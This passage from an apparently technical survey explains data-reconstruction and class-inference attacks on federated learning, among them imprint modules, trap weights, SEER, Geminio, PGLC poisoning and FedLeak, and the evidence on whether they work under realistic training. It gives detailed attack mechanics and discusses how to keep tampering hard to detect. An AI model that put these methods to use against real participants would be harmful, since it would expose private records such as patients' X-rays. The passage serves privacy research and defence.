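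A passive server can also attempt class inference. If it has similar auxiliary data, it can target one participant's version of a class, as Wang and colleagues did with mGAN-AI.

### How an active server separates records

An ordinary gradient mixes information from multiple records, but an active server can alter the model so that only a few records, ideally one, contribute to each part of the gradient. Shi and colleagues call this gradient sparsification.

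Fowl, Geiping and colleagues did this in *Robbing the Fed* (2021) by inserting two fully connected layers, the "imprint module", near the network's input. The first layer, like Diana and colleagues' slices, separates records by giving its neurons different thresholds for the same property, such as brightness.

Suppose images have two pixels, and a batch contains (0.2, 0.4), (0.5, 0.7) and (0.9, 0.7), with average brightnesses of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. One neuron activates above a brightness of 0.5 and its neighbour above 0.7. The next layer treats both neurons identically, so an image has the same error signal at every neuron it activates. Let the signals be 0.4 for the middle image and −0.2 for the brightest. The gradients are then:

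| | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron with threshold 0.5 | (0.02, 0.14) | 0.2 |
| Neuron with threshold 0.7 | (−0.18, −0.14) | −0.2 |
| Difference | (0.20, 0.28) | 0.4 |

Dividing the differences gives (0.5, 0.7), the middle image.

The server needs a rough idea of how brightness varies among the participant's images, so that it can set the thresholds to make an image about equally likely to fall in any interval. Fowl and colleagues reconstruct a batch of 64 photos using 300 intervals. If every interval is equally likely, each photo has an 81% chance of being the only one in its interval.

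In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (2021), Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues kept the architecture and changed only the weights. About half of each neuron's "trap weights" are negative and half are positive, and the server multiplies the positive ones by a factor $s < 1$. The negative part then outweighs the positive part for most images, so the neuron activates only for an image that happens to be bright where its weights are positive. The best values of $s$ were 0.99 for ImageNet, 0.95 for CIFAR-10 and 0.7 for MNIST, where most pixels are black. At 0.99 the weights look almost random, which Boenisch and colleagues say makes participants less likely to notice them.

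With trap weights, the number of records that activate a neuron roughly follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of one, so about 37% of neurons respond to exactly one record. But several neurons can isolate the same record. According to Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 1,000 neurons with trap weights recover only about half of a batch of 100 records.

Their own active attack aims for a different mix of neurons. Because their cascade subtracts each record once it has recovered it, a neuron that responds to two records becomes useful as soon as one of them is known. They took the proportions from the theory of error-correcting codes. In the basic version, for a batch of $B$ records, the share of neurons that respond to $d$ records should be

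$$\rho(1) = \frac{1}{B}, \qquad \rho(d) = \frac{1}{d(d-1)} \quad \text{for } d \ge 2$$

Half the neurons then respond to two records, a sixth to three and a twelfth to four. Only one neuron in $B$ isolates a record, so Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi use a more robust version that adds neurons where the cascade might stall. The server approximates these shares mainly by adjusting the biases. On many datasets, this method recovered more than 90% of the records in batches of several hundred from a single round, far more than the passive cascade did.

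### Choosing a record or a participant

An active server can also make one record dominate the gradient. Wen, Geiping and colleagues set the classification layer's weights to zero for every class except the target in *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification*. The altered model recognises the target class poorly, so records of that class produce large gradients, while the zeros block almost all of the error signal from other records. The server can then run ordinary gradient matching on the resulting gradient.

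In two newer attacks, the server uses training to find how to alter the shared model. In SEER, by Garov and colleagues, it trains the model together with a secret decoder, which extracts one image with a chosen property, such as the darkest in the batch, and cancels out the others. In Geminio, by Shan and colleagues, the attacker chooses whose data to search and types a description of what to look for, such as "any weapons" or "human faces". A vision-language model, which scores how well images match a text, then guides the alteration so that matching images dominate the participant's gradient.

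Even a server that receives only the sum of the updates can sometimes isolate one participant's update. In gradient isolation, it sends everyone except the victim a model with a ReLU layer that always outputs zero. Their gradients vanish, so the sum contains only the victim's. The server can also fill the round with fake participants whose updates it knows.

In analytical decomposition, the server keeps the model fixed over several rounds and compares the summed updates from different groups. If the updates from hospitals A and B add up to 8, those from B and C to 10, and those from A and C to 12, then A's update must be 5, B's 3 and C's 7. Lam and colleagues' version infers who took part in each round from summary statistics on how often each device participated. They tested it with up to 1,000 participants.

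### How visible the changes are

Wang and Li (2025) argue in *Hear No Evil* that altered-model attacks cannot be both highly effective and stealthy. Inserted layers are the easiest alteration to stop. If the participant's own software defines the network, PyTorch and TensorFlow will either ignore an unexpected layer in the server's parameters or report an error. This doesn't help if the server also supplies the training program, as it does in the typical round that Avent and colleagues describe.

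A participant can also check the weights for signs of tampering before it trains. In an imprint module, all the neurons have the same weights, and their biases are in sorted order. Trap weights work only if the image reaches a fully connected layer more or less intact, so in a convolutional network the server must also turn the filters into simple pass-throughs, each with one large entry and the rest near zero. An older warning signal measured only whether one record dominated the gradient. Wang and Li found that it stayed near 0 under the imprint attack, far below its alarm threshold of 1, because the attack separates many records without making any of them dominant.

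Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested four attacks that were supposed to be harder to notice: SEER, Geminio and two that rearrange weights by hand without adding layers. Participants compared each new model with the one they had kept from the last round they joined, checking whether neurons had become too alike, whether the loss on their own records had jumped, and whether the gradients had shrunk. Under SEER and Geminio, the victim's accuracy on its own data collapsed as soon as the altered model arrived.

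The checks detected every attack in all 22 configurations, which had either 10 or 100 participants. False alarms were below 1% in 19 of them. The worst rate was 34%, which would make a participant abandon about one honest round in three. More cautious thresholds reduced that rate to 4% and still detected nearly every attack. The loss check took one to three seconds per round on a data-centre GPU and the gradient check took longer, and both would be much slower on a phone.

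This is strong evidence that the checks work against the four attacks as published, but those attacks weren't designed to evade them. A server could train a version of SEER or Geminio that also keeps the participant's loss steady, though this might make the attack less effective. It is also unclear whether the checks would catch Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack, which mainly changes biases. The neurons therefore needn't become alike, although the loss might still jump.

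Wang and Li think SEER's more basic weakness is its reliance on batch normalisation, which rescales each image's features using the mean and variance of the whole batch. This lets the altered model compare images within a batch and pick out the darkest, which works over 90% of the time even with 512 images. Without batch normalisation, the server would have to fix a brightness range in advance, and the chance that exactly one image from a large batch falls within that range is at most about 37%. Many newer networks don't use batch normalisation, and it often works badly in federated learning. Carletti and colleagues point out that Wang and Li's argument is mainly theoretical. It also doesn't rule out other learned attacks.

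When the server alters the model to attack a participant, that participant's update contributes little to the actual task, even if nobody notices the change. A server that wants a good model therefore can't attack everyone in every round.

### A passive participant

A passive participant can calculate only the combined update of everyone else. If there is just one other participant, it can attack that participant's update almost as well as a passive server could. Reconstruction quickly becomes harder with more participants. If 50 participants each use a batch of 32 records, the server can attack 32 records at a time, but a participant has to work from an update that combines 1,568 records from the other 49. Even if it recovers a record, it usually can't tell whose it is.

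Wilson, in *Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers' Image Data*, argues that a passive participant can reconstruct other participants' images. Two papers from 2025 tested such an attacker as a baseline, and it performed poorly in both. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Private Training Data in Federated Learning from Clients*, applied three standard gradient matching methods to the combined update of 10 participants with batches of 32 colour photos, and all three methods returned noise.

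*Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* reports more success with MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing, again with 10 participants. The attacker searched for images using a pretrained autoencoder, a network that compresses images and restores them. In the first round, the root mean squared error (the square root of the MSE) was as low as 0.29 for digits and 0.33 for clothing, and some shapes were recognisable. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a uniform grey image of average brightness would have an error of about 0.31 for digits and 0.35 for clothing, so these results are little evidence that the attacker recovered records.

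Class inference suits a passive participant much better, because it can invert the shared models, as in *FedInverse*, without having to separate anyone's updates.

### An active participant

A participant can't choose the model that others receive, but its updates influence that model. Hitaj and colleagues' attacker used this influence for class inference, by training the shared model on mislabelled synthetic images. The two 2025 papers use the same influence for data reconstruction.

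Wei and colleagues call their attack Poisoning Gradient Leakage from Client (PGLC). It requires several malicious participants who work together:

1. They wait until the shared model has nearly finished training, then pick a target class.
2. They train a private copy to fail on this class while still handling the others well. If they have no images of the class, they first synthesise some by class inference from the shared model.
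3. Over one or more rounds, they send updates that pull the shared model towards this copy. They mix in an ordinary gradient so that the server is less likely to reject the updates as outliers.
4. In every later round, they calculate the combined update and search for an image of the target class that would have produced it.

Like Hitaj and colleagues' invented label, the poisoning gives records of the target class larger gradients. If the poisoned model gives most images a 99.9% probability of belonging to their correct class, but gives an image of the target class only 0.1%, the target image's gradient is about a thousand times as large as any other's. The model must be nearly trained for this to work, because earlier in training the other images would also have large gradients.

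The experiments had 10 to 50 participants, about 20% of them malicious, and mostly used batches of 8 to 32 photos. In one test, the attack still worked when 7.5% of participants were malicious, which is three out of 40 but would be 375 in a system with 5,000 phones. In the comparison with standard methods, PGLC's images had PSNRs of 10 to 17 dB and LPIPS scores between 0.27 and 0.54, even when the attackers started without any images of the class. These images clearly contain something from the target class, but measuring how much of it came from the particular record would also require comparing them with other images of that class.

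PGLC also depends on which images happen to be in the round. The attackers can't choose a person or even know whether a round contains an image of the target class, so they have to attack every combined update and wait for one that does. The main tests had exactly one target image in the round. With two or four, features of similar images mixed together, especially when one participant held them all. The attack would therefore do badly against hospital C, which has all the tuberculosis X-rays and would often have several in a batch.

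Wei and colleagues consider the attack stealthy because it generally leaves the shared model's test accuracy intact. Accuracy did hold when the attackers knew the distribution of every class. When they knew less, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 70% to between 62% and 65%. Losing one class out of 100 would explain only about one percentage point of that drop.

The attack in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* needs only one malicious participant out of 10. That participant knows the architecture, the number of participants and the batch size, and tries to reconstruct everyone's images at once. Its strategy is almost the opposite of PGLC's. It keeps the shared model badly trained, because gradients generally reveal less as training progresses. One way to do this is to send the negative of its own gradient, so that the server's step partly undoes the others' training.

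The paper supports this with an upper bound on the reconstruction error that rises as training progresses. This doesn't prove that the error itself rises, but in the experiments the error generally did. The gain from active interference was small. When the attacker trained on images with a planted pattern and false labels, the error after 10 rounds was between 1% and 11% lower than for a passive participant, depending on the dataset and how the network was initialised. Sending negative gradients tended to help more, but it reduced the final accuracy on digits from 81% to 48%, which the other participants would surely notice.

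### An outsider with the finished model

An outsider has no updates to match, so its natural attack is class inference. If it has the parameters, it can use any method that inverts a finished model. If it can only submit inputs, the confidence scores may be enough, and Wei and colleagues mention newer attacks that need only the predicted label. The outsider has to know which labels the model uses, and a generator trained on similar public images helps a lot. An outsider can sometimes recover actual records too, but only under special conditions, such as those in which Haim and colleagues or Balle and colleagues succeeded.

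The finished model combines what it learned from every participant, so the outsider can't normally link an image to any one of them. The outsider can do so only when it knows that a single participant holds all the data for a class. For example, if everyone knows that hospital C treats all the region's tuberculosis patients, a synthetic tuberculosis X-ray must reflect C's data.

Class inference needs less access than data reconstruction because the attacker uses the model for the task it was trained on, such as scoring whether an image shows tuberculosis. For the same reason, it works only for classes that are among the model's labels. Suppose some of hospital C's patients have pacemakers. The hospitals' model has no pacemaker score for an attacker to maximise. A pacemaker could appear in a synthetic tuberculosis image if the model associates the two, but the attacker can't target pacemakers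 directly. Data reconstruction isn't limited to labelled classes. If the attack recovers one of these patients' X-rays from the gradient, the pacemaker will be in it, whether or not the model has a label for it.

The table compares the five positions in plain federated learning. Everyone who receives the model's parameters also knows its architecture.

| Attacker | What it observes | Data reconstruction | Class inference | What it needs beforehand | Can it single out a participant? |
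|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive server | Each participant's update | Yes, best with small batches | Yes | Similar data for class inference; optional for reconstruction | Yes |
| Active server | Updates computed on models it has altered | Yes, from larger batches | Yes | Often statistics or samples of similar data | Yes, and sometimes a type of record |
| Passive participant | Shared models; the others' combined update | Weak, unless very few take part | Yes | The label and usually similar data; for reconstruction, its own weight in the average | Only if there is one other participant |
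| Active participant | The same, from a model it has influenced | Possible in small groups, with poor images | Yes | The label; for PGLC, several accomplices and a nearly trained model | No, only a class |
| Outsider | The finished model or its outputs | Only in special cases | Yes | The label and usually similar data | Only if it knows that one participant holds the class |

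## Whether data reconstruction works under realistic training

Many of the reconstructions described so far came from experiments that favored the attacker. The participant computed a single gradient from a handful of records on an untrained model and sent it back. The experimenters gave the attacker the labels, and sometimes public data that closely resembled the participant's. Du, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* that a passive server does far worse without this help, and that gradient inversion is only a limited threat to practical systems. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* reaches much the same conclusion.

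Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*. They tested their attack, FedLeak, with larger batches, medical images, pretrained models and several local steps, and concluded that a passive server can still reconstruct participants' data. The two sides disagree most about batch size and trained models, and least about local steps.

### Larger batches

Du and colleagues ran four gradient matching attacks on an untrained ResNet-18, with batches of 1 to 100 images and resolutions from 32×32 to 512×512 pixels. The attacks worked well for batches of fewer than 30 images and resolutions below 64×64, but worked poorly on larger batches or higher resolutions. In one comparison, LPIPS (lower means a closer reconstruction) rose from 0.034 for a batch of 5 images to 0.123 for a batch of 100. Du and colleagues consider an image unrecognisable once its LPIPS exceeds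 0.1.

They also prove that if a batch has $B$ records with $D$ numbers each, and the gradient has only $p < BD$ entries, some other batch will produce the same gradient. Realistic batches are far below this limit. Fan and colleagues give the example of a network with 4,902,090 parameters and a batch of 128 handwritten digits, which contains 100,352 pixels, so the attacker has nearly 49 equations for every unknown. Du and colleagues accept that the practical limit is much lower than the theoretical one, partly because attackers have limited computing power.

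Fan and colleagues think older attacks fail because the search stops before it reaches the answer, not because several answers fit the gradient. They ran one such attack, iDLG, on single images and a small fully connected network. It returned noisy images whose gradients differed from the real one by 0.15 to 0.2. When they instead added noise to the original image, changing each pixel by as much as 16/255, its gradient changed by less than 0.1. The noisy reconstructions therefore weren't alternative solutions, because they didn't match the gradient. This is convincing for single images, but Fan and colleagues don't address batches, where a change to one image can offset a change to another.

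FedLeak changes the search to match only the half of the gradient's entries that are largest in the candidate's own gradient. Before each step, it also calculates the slope where that step would land and mixes it with the slope at the current point. Suppose the attacker minimises $x^2$, starting at 0.5 with a step size of 1. The slope there is 1, so an ordinary step lands at −0.5, where the slope is −1, and the next step returns to 0.5. Mixing 70% of the slope at 0.5 with 30% of the slope at −0.5 gives 0.4, so the search moves to 0.1 instead, closer to the minimum at 0.

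On CIFAR-10 photos in batches of 16, FedLeak had an average PSNR of 23.1 dB, compared with 9.9 to 11.3 dB for three older attacks. With batches of 64, it still reached 19.8 dB. Fan and colleagues also tested it on images of lung and colon tissue, some of it cancerous, using a ResNet-10 pretrained on ImageNet. There, PSNR fell from 18.4 dB for batches of 16 to 16.1 dB for batches of 64. If these results hold for ordinary networks, the limit of about 30 small images that Du and colleagues found is mainly due to the attacks they tested.

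### FedLeak on an ordinary network

Kaiming Zhu, Yang and colleagues, in *Cracking Federated Privacy* (2026), tested FedLeak on the same tissue images, also in batches of 16, using Breaching, a popular framework for comparing gradient attacks. With ImageNet-pretrained weights, FedLeak scored 12.3 dB instead of 18.4. Their use of a ResNet-18 rather than a ResNet-10 probably doesn't explain the difference, because Fan and colleagues found slightly better reconstructions on the deeper network.

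When Kaiming Zhu and colleagues ran the released FedLeak code unchanged, it did much better. They found two differences between its setup and theirs. The FedLeak code replaces ReLU with Sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function. It also computes gradients in training mode, in which batch normalisation uses the mean and variance of the current batch, while Breaching typically uses fixed values. Real participants use training mode, so FedLeak's setup is more realistic in this respect.

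The choice of Sigmoid is harder to justify, since modern image classifiers rarely use it. The released code adjusts the parameters of a generator that produces the images, rather than the pixels themselves. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* tested another attack of this type and found that it worked only on networks with Sigmoid. Most of the inputs to the activation function lay between −2 and 2, where Sigmoid is almost a straight line, which makes the network easier to invert.

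Kaiming Zhu and colleagues didn't test the two differences separately, and they had to adapt FedLeak slightly to run it in Breaching, so they haven't established the cause. Even so, FedLeak's scores are weak evidence about ordinary ReLU networks until someone reproduces them on such networks.

Kaiming Zhu and colleagues' own attack supports the sceptics on batch size. On an untrained ResNet-18, it reconstructed single CIFAR-10 photos at 47.7 dB, compared with 25.5 dB for the best of six other attacks. With batches of 16, its score dropped to 13.6 dB. On batches of 16 celebrity faces, it averaged 13.2 dB across four kinds of initial weights, while an older attack, HFGradInv, averaged 13.4 dB.

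### Several local steps

Under FedAvg, the server receives the change in a participant's model after many local steps. If it divides this change by the learning rate and treats the result as one gradient, it gets the gradient at the starting model plus the gradients from all the later steps. Du and colleagues show for a fully connected network that the later gradients shift the reconstruction away from the real record, and that the error grows with the number of steps.

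The table shows the results of two sets of experiments. In Du and colleagues' experiments, the participant trained on the same few photos at every step. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the participant used a new batch of 16 tissue images at each step, so after 12 steps the update contained information from 192 images.

| Local steps | Du and colleagues: 4 CIFAR-10 photos (LPIPS, lower is better) | Du and colleagues: 8 CIFAR-100 photos (LPIPS, lower is better) | Fan and colleagues: batches of 16 tissue images (PSNR, higher is better) |
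|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 18.4 dB |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.040 | 16.7 dB |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.117 | 15.6 dB |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.227 | 14.3 dB |
| 12 | not tested | not tested | 13.6 dB |

Fan and colleagues emphasise that FedLeak still recovers something after 12 steps. Three volunteers compared its reconstructions with the originals and judged that 20.4% overlapped strongly in content, compared with 0.35% for an older attack. The average SSIM was 0.68, which a plain grey image would be unlikely to reach. But tissue images of the same type have a lot in common, and the volunteers didn't compare the reconstructions with images from outside the participant's data.

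*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* tested Geiping and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-100 with three kinds of server. The best-informed server knew the participant's learning rate, batch size and number of passes, and simulated the local training on its candidate images. When the participant made five passes in batches of 16, this server scored 14.9 dB. A server that guessed the settings scored 12.2 dB, and one that treated the whole update as a single gradient scored 11.0 dB. None of these reconstructions is good, since a plain grey rectangle can score 14 dB. Additional passes made little difference to the best-informed server, which scored 14.5 dB after one pass and 15.2 dB after two.

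Simulating every local step takes a lot of computation. *NL-SME*, by Xia, Yu and colleagues, avoids this by matching only the average gradient across the steps, which the server gets by dividing the update by the number of steps and the learning rate. An earlier method, SME, tries to match this average with the candidate images' gradient at a single model, somewhere on the straight line between the starting and final models. NL-SME lets the model move off the line and averages the gradients at two models on either side of it.

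Two models can approximate a participant's average gradient better than one. Suppose the gradient for a parameter $w$ is $w^2$, and the participant's two local steps start from $w = 3$ and $w = 1$. The gradients are 9 and 1, with an average of 5. The gradient at the halfway point, $w = 2$, is only 4, but averaging the gradients one unit above and one unit below that point gives the correct value of 5.

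On CIFAR-100, NL-SME scored 4.65 dB higher than SME with the same number of gradient calculations. NL-SME assumes that the server knows all the labels and local settings and sees the participant's individual update. Xia and colleagues warn that a close match to the update doesn't guarantee a close match to the images.

Local steps thus weaken newer attacks less, but nobody in this dispute argues that they have no effect. Fan and colleagues suggest local steps as a defense, since going from 1 step to 12 lowered FedLeak's score by about 5 dB and the model's accuracy by only about 5 percentage points. Twelve steps is also few compared with the earlier FedAvg example, where even hospital C takes 25.

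### Trained models and initial weights

Du and colleagues trained nine kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds and attacked them during training with Geiping and colleagues' method. For VGG-11, the PSNR of the reconstructions stayed below 10 dB after about 15 rounds. Du and colleagues conclude that gradient inversion works only early in training. They argue that small changes to an image alter the gradient more abruptly in a trained model, so the attack's search gets stuck more easily. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* also found trained models harder to attack, but attributes this to different images producing more similar gradients, which makes it harder to tell which image produced a given gradient. Kaiming Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work by Wang, Hugh and Li and by Ye and colleagues in which reconstructions also became noisy after several rounds.

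But their own results contradict the claim that attacks work only early on. They attacked single CIFAR-10 photos at five stages of training, up to a model with 95% accuracy, and averaged about 33 dB. On faces, the average LPIPS was 0.292 for a fully trained model, better than the 0.445 for one of the untrained models. They used photos the model hadn't trained on, as if a new participant had just joined. A participant whose records the model already fits well would send smaller gradients and might be harder to attack.

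Most of the evidence that trained models are still vulnerable to reconstruction from batches comes from Fan and colleagues, and the doubts about FedLeak described above apply to it. In the first round, their reconstructions from batches of 32 tissue images scored 19.6 dB with randomly initialised weights and 17.7 dB with pretrained ones. The scores barely changed after the first few rounds.

Reconstruction quality also varies a great deal among untrained models. Kaiming Zhu and colleagues ran Geiping and colleagues' attack on single CIFAR-10 photos, changing only how the initial weights were drawn. The attack scored 37.9 dB with weights from a uniform distribution and 22.7 dB with weights from a normal distribution. The gradients in the second case had more zero entries, and across the experiments, reconstructions were worse when the gradients had more zeros.

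Their attack tries to make the search less sensitive to these zeros. It first matches the direction of the gradient, with extra weight on the nonzero entries, and then matches the size of each entry. This raised the average score across uniform, normal and two other kinds of initial weights from 32.9 to 41.4 dB. An attack can therefore look much better or worse on one untrained network than on another, even if the architecture and data are the same.

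*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* tested the fishing attack, in which an active server alters the classification layer to isolate one record. The attack worked better on trained models than on untrained ones, possibly because trained models extract more useful features.

### Labels, settings and public data

Du and colleagues rank attackers' assumptions from 0 to 5. Level 0 covers what any server has, such as the gradient and the model, and level 1 adds general facts about images, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. They regard the higher levels as strong assumptions: knowing the participant's data distribution (level 2), training settings (level 3), or batch normalisation means and variances (level 4), and being able to alter the protocol or model (level 5).

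The ranking of training settings is questionable. Du and colleagues write that the server typically doesn't know a participant's learning rate or batch size. But *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes a typical round in which the server supplies the training program, including these settings. In such a system, the relevant results are those for a server that knows the settings.

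Knowing the labels also made little difference to FedLeak on ImageNet. Fan and colleagues inferred the labels from the gradient, with 100% accuracy for batches of 32 and 92% for batches of 128, but FedLeak's score fell by only one to two decibels without this step. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a batch seldom contains many images from the same one. The hospitals' model has only three, so the attacker would have to work out how many X-rays belong to each.

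The sceptics' argument about public data is stronger. Du and colleagues tested an attack whose generator was trained on ImageNet. It did much worse on cartoons, unfamiliar textures and other images unlike those in ImageNet. Even reconstructions of ordinary photos lost details. Clocks had the right outline but showed the wrong time, and numbers and text were illegible.

*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* went further and replaced the participant's gradient with random noise. An attack that searches a pretrained generator's inputs still produced plausible images of the right kind, because it had the labels. Plausible images from such an attack are therefore not evidence of data reconstruction unless the experimenters also run this kind of control.

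### Where the studies contradict each other

Some of the disagreements come from different definitions of failure. Kaiming Zhu and colleagues describe reconstructions of 224×224-pixel faces with an average LPIPS of 0.445 as recognisable, but all of them would be failures by Du and colleagues' threshold of 0.1. That threshold may suit small photos, but it doesn't work for larger ones. A recognisable face that has shifted by a few pixels can also have a very poor PSNR.

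On three questions, the results themselves point in different directions:

| Question | One result | Conflicting result |
|---|---|---|
| Are records with the same label harder to recover? | Yes. For four CIFAR-10 photos, PSNR fell from 22.0 dB with no shared labels to 14.0 dB when all four had the same one (*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*) | No. For 32 tissue images, PSNR was 17.7 dB with five classes per participant and 18.8 dB with one (Fan and colleagues) |
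| Do larger networks protect the data? | Yes. One photo was harder to recover from a ResNet-50 than a batch of 64 from a ResNet-18 (*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*) | No. PSNR rose from 17.7 dB on a ResNet-10 to 18.9 dB on a ResNet-34 (Fan and colleagues) |
| Does it help to know the participant's batch size and other settings? | Yes. LPIPS was 0.114 with them and 0.328 when the server treated the update as one gradient (*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*) | Hardly. LPIPS was 0.143 with them and 0.145 without, after ten local steps (Du and colleagues) |

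The conflicting results on shared labels may partly come from how reconstructions were scored. Fan and colleagues compared each original with the most similar reconstruction in the batch. If all 32 images show the same type of tissue, a close match is more likely even if the attack got the details wrong.

A larger network gives the attacker more equations but also makes the search harder. FedLeak is designed to search better, so it may be able to use the extra equations where Geiping and colleagues' method gets stuck. FedLeak's use of Sigmoid could also explain why the results differ.

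The third conflict could come from the learning rate. If a participant's model barely changes during local training, all its gradients are computed with nearly the same weights, so treating the update as a single gradient reduces reconstruction quality only slightly. With a larger learning rate, it reduces quality much more.

### What the exact methods overtake

Du and colleagues wrote that a passive server can calculate only a single image exactly, and only from a shallow network, but the single-image limit is out of date. *SPEAR++* recovers complete batches of up to 150 small photos from a wide enough network, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's passive attack recovers most records in batches of 64 on most of the datasets they tested. Neither attack needs known labels or similar public data. For networks that start with a fully connected layer, sceptics can therefore no longer assume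 that an attacker needs a small batch, known labels or similar data.

The premise about trained models is also weaker for these networks. Du and colleagues attribute the failure on trained models to the difficulty of the search, but reconstruction by division doesn't involve a search. Training may still change which neurons respond to which records. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi used random initial weights, so their recovery rates don't apply directly to a trained model.

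The sceptics' findings about convolutional networks still stand, because there these methods recover only features, not pixels.

Local steps remain the biggest obstacle. The recovery rates for the exact methods come from single gradients, computed at a model that the server knows. Several steps don't automatically defeat the division, however. At every step, a record adds its own values, multiplied by an error signal, to the change in a first-layer neuron's weights. If record $x_i$ has error signal $e_{ij}^{(s)}$ at neuron $j$ in step $s$, including any averaging over the batch, and the learning rate is $\eta$, the total changes are

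$$\Delta w_j = -\eta \sum_i \Big(\sum_s e_{ij}^{(s)}\Big)\, x_i, \qquad \Delta b_j = -\eta \sum_i \sum_s e_{ij}^{(s)}.$$

Suppose only the record (2, −1, 3) activates the neuron, with error signals of 0.5 in the first step and 0.3 in the second. Apart from the factor $-\eta$, the weights change by a total of (1.6, −0.8, 2.4) and the bias by 0.8. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change still gives (2, −1, 3).

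Isolating a record is harder here because the neuron must stay inactive for every other record in all the local batches. For hospital A, that means 599 other X-rays instead of 19. The neuron's weights also shift during training, so a record that didn't activate it at first may do so later. In Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's cascade, the attacker also has to calculate a recovered record's error signals to subtract it, but under FedAvg these depend on intermediate models that the server never receives.

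### Evidence from deployed systems

To find realistic settings, Fan and colleagues looked at published applications and at the introductory examples that come with federated learning software. They settled on batch sizes of 16 to 64. The examples use 32 to 64 for Flower, 64 for PySyft and 20 for TensorFlow Federated. Many medical papers don't state their batch size. For local training, the most common choices were a single step and a single pass over the data.

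A hospital that sends one gradient from a batch of 16 is exposed to nearly all the attacks discussed here, but one that makes a full pass over thousands of X-rays before sending an update is much harder to attack. Du and colleagues point out that participants typically hold thousands or tens of thousands of records, whereas Fan and colleagues gave each simulated participant 200. Published papers and software examples are also an imperfect guide to how companies and hospitals configure their real systems.

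The experiments on both sides used public datasets and simulated participants. Kaiming Zhu and colleagues state that they didn't attack production systems or try to extract data from working services. From their results, they expect the greatest risk on devices that process little data per round, such as phones, and less risk in large systems with more local training.

Incident reports would not settle how common such attacks are, because participants can't detect a passive one.

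## Whether a synthetic class member reveals training data

Even a perfect synthetic tuberculosis X-ray may resemble the X-rays of hospital C's patients no more closely than those of patients elsewhere. Melis and colleagues argue that producing such an image, called a class representative, does not by itself breach anyone's privacy, while Hitaj and colleagues argue that it can, depending on what the class contains.

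### Melis and colleagues' argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A useful classifier has to reveal something about what its classes look like.
2. To breach privacy, an attacker must learn more about the training records than about other members of the same classes.
3. Class inference produces images that resemble the training records only when all members of a class look alike.

If all members of a class look alike, a synthetic image of the class also resembles members that were never in the training data, so its likeness to the victim's records isn't evidence of a breach. For example, a synthetic 9 looks like the victim's 9s because handwritten 9s look alike. The faces that Melis and colleagues generated for the class "female" were generic because women's faces vary. Melis and colleagues see no evidence that Hitaj and colleagues' attack can even tell a training image from a random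 member of its class, and think its results simply show that "ML works as it should".

The evidence for the first premise is good. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model's vulnerability to inversion rises with its predictive power, because both depend on a strong correlation between features and labels. Mazzone and colleagues ran the 2015 face attack on a model at several stages of training and found that the results looked more like the training examples as training progressed. They attribute this to the model generalising better. If they are right, the likeness grows because the model has learned more about the class as a whole, and it need not have memorised any record.

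Melis and colleagues allow one exception to the third premise, for what they call pathological overfitting. If the training records make up the entire class, a representative of the class must reflect those records.

The second premise is the most disputable, because it is a definition of privacy and depends on what one compares. In a face recognition model, each class is one person, say Alice, and its members are photos of Alice. An attacker who learns what Alice looks like has learned as much about her other photos as about those in the training data, so by this definition there is no breach. But the attacker has learned much more about Alice than about people who took no part in the training, so there is a breach if one compares people instead of photos. The same choice of unit distinguishes record-level from participant-level differential privacy.

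### Hitaj and colleagues' four cases

A year earlier, Hitaj and colleagues had accepted that not everyone would regard their results as privacy violations. They gave four examples of what a victim's device might hold.

If the training class contains ordinary medical records, the attacker gets generic records and may learn nothing of interest. If the records all come from cancer patients, the attacker gets records of patients who don't exist but who all have cancer. Hitaj and colleagues think that this may be a violation in some contexts. However, their attacker knows the class labels in advance, so an attacker who sees a "cancer" label already knows that somebody in the project had cancer patients. The synthetic records also show what cancer looks like, but most of that information is in textbooks. *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* (Li, Bai and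 colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about disease diagnosis in general. The attacker could still learn something about the hospital if its patients were unusual, for instance if nearly all of them were children, but would learn nothing about any one patient.

If a device holds pornography, the generator will produce similar scenes. Hitaj and colleagues add that police could use the attack on someone who holds child abuse images or terrorist training material. The secret here is about the device's owner, so the attacker needs to connect the class to that owner, not recover a particular image. A participant can make that connection only if it knows that nobody else holds the class.

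For speech data, the generator will produce babble made of word-like sounds, so the attacker doesn't learn what anyone said, but may learn which language the speaker uses or whether the speaker is male or female. This describes one person if the class contains only that person's recordings, and a group otherwise.

If the class consists of photos of Alice, the generator will produce faces that resemble her, and may also reveal details such as glasses or brown hair. The attacker then learns about an identifiable person, even without recovering a photo. How much it learns depends on what it already knew. The attack adds little if the label is "Alice" and her photo is on her employer's website. But if the label is "user 17", the face may reveal that user 17 is Alice, and therefore that she took part in the training.

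Hitaj and colleagues suggest judging such cases by asking whether people would use a system that let others recover images "effectively indistinguishable from the ones in my picture folder". This test works for Alice but is too broad in general. A system that let others recover images like those in a folder of handwritten 9s would also fail it, although anyone can produce a 9 without attacking the model. In the cases where the attacker learns something private, the class itself is private, either because it consists of one person's data or because the fact that someone holds such data is secret.

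### Whether the face is really Alice's

The Alice example assumes that the attack produces her face. Most experiments check this with an evaluation classifier, but a classifier of this kind accepted Wen and colleagues' noise-like images with over 90% confidence.

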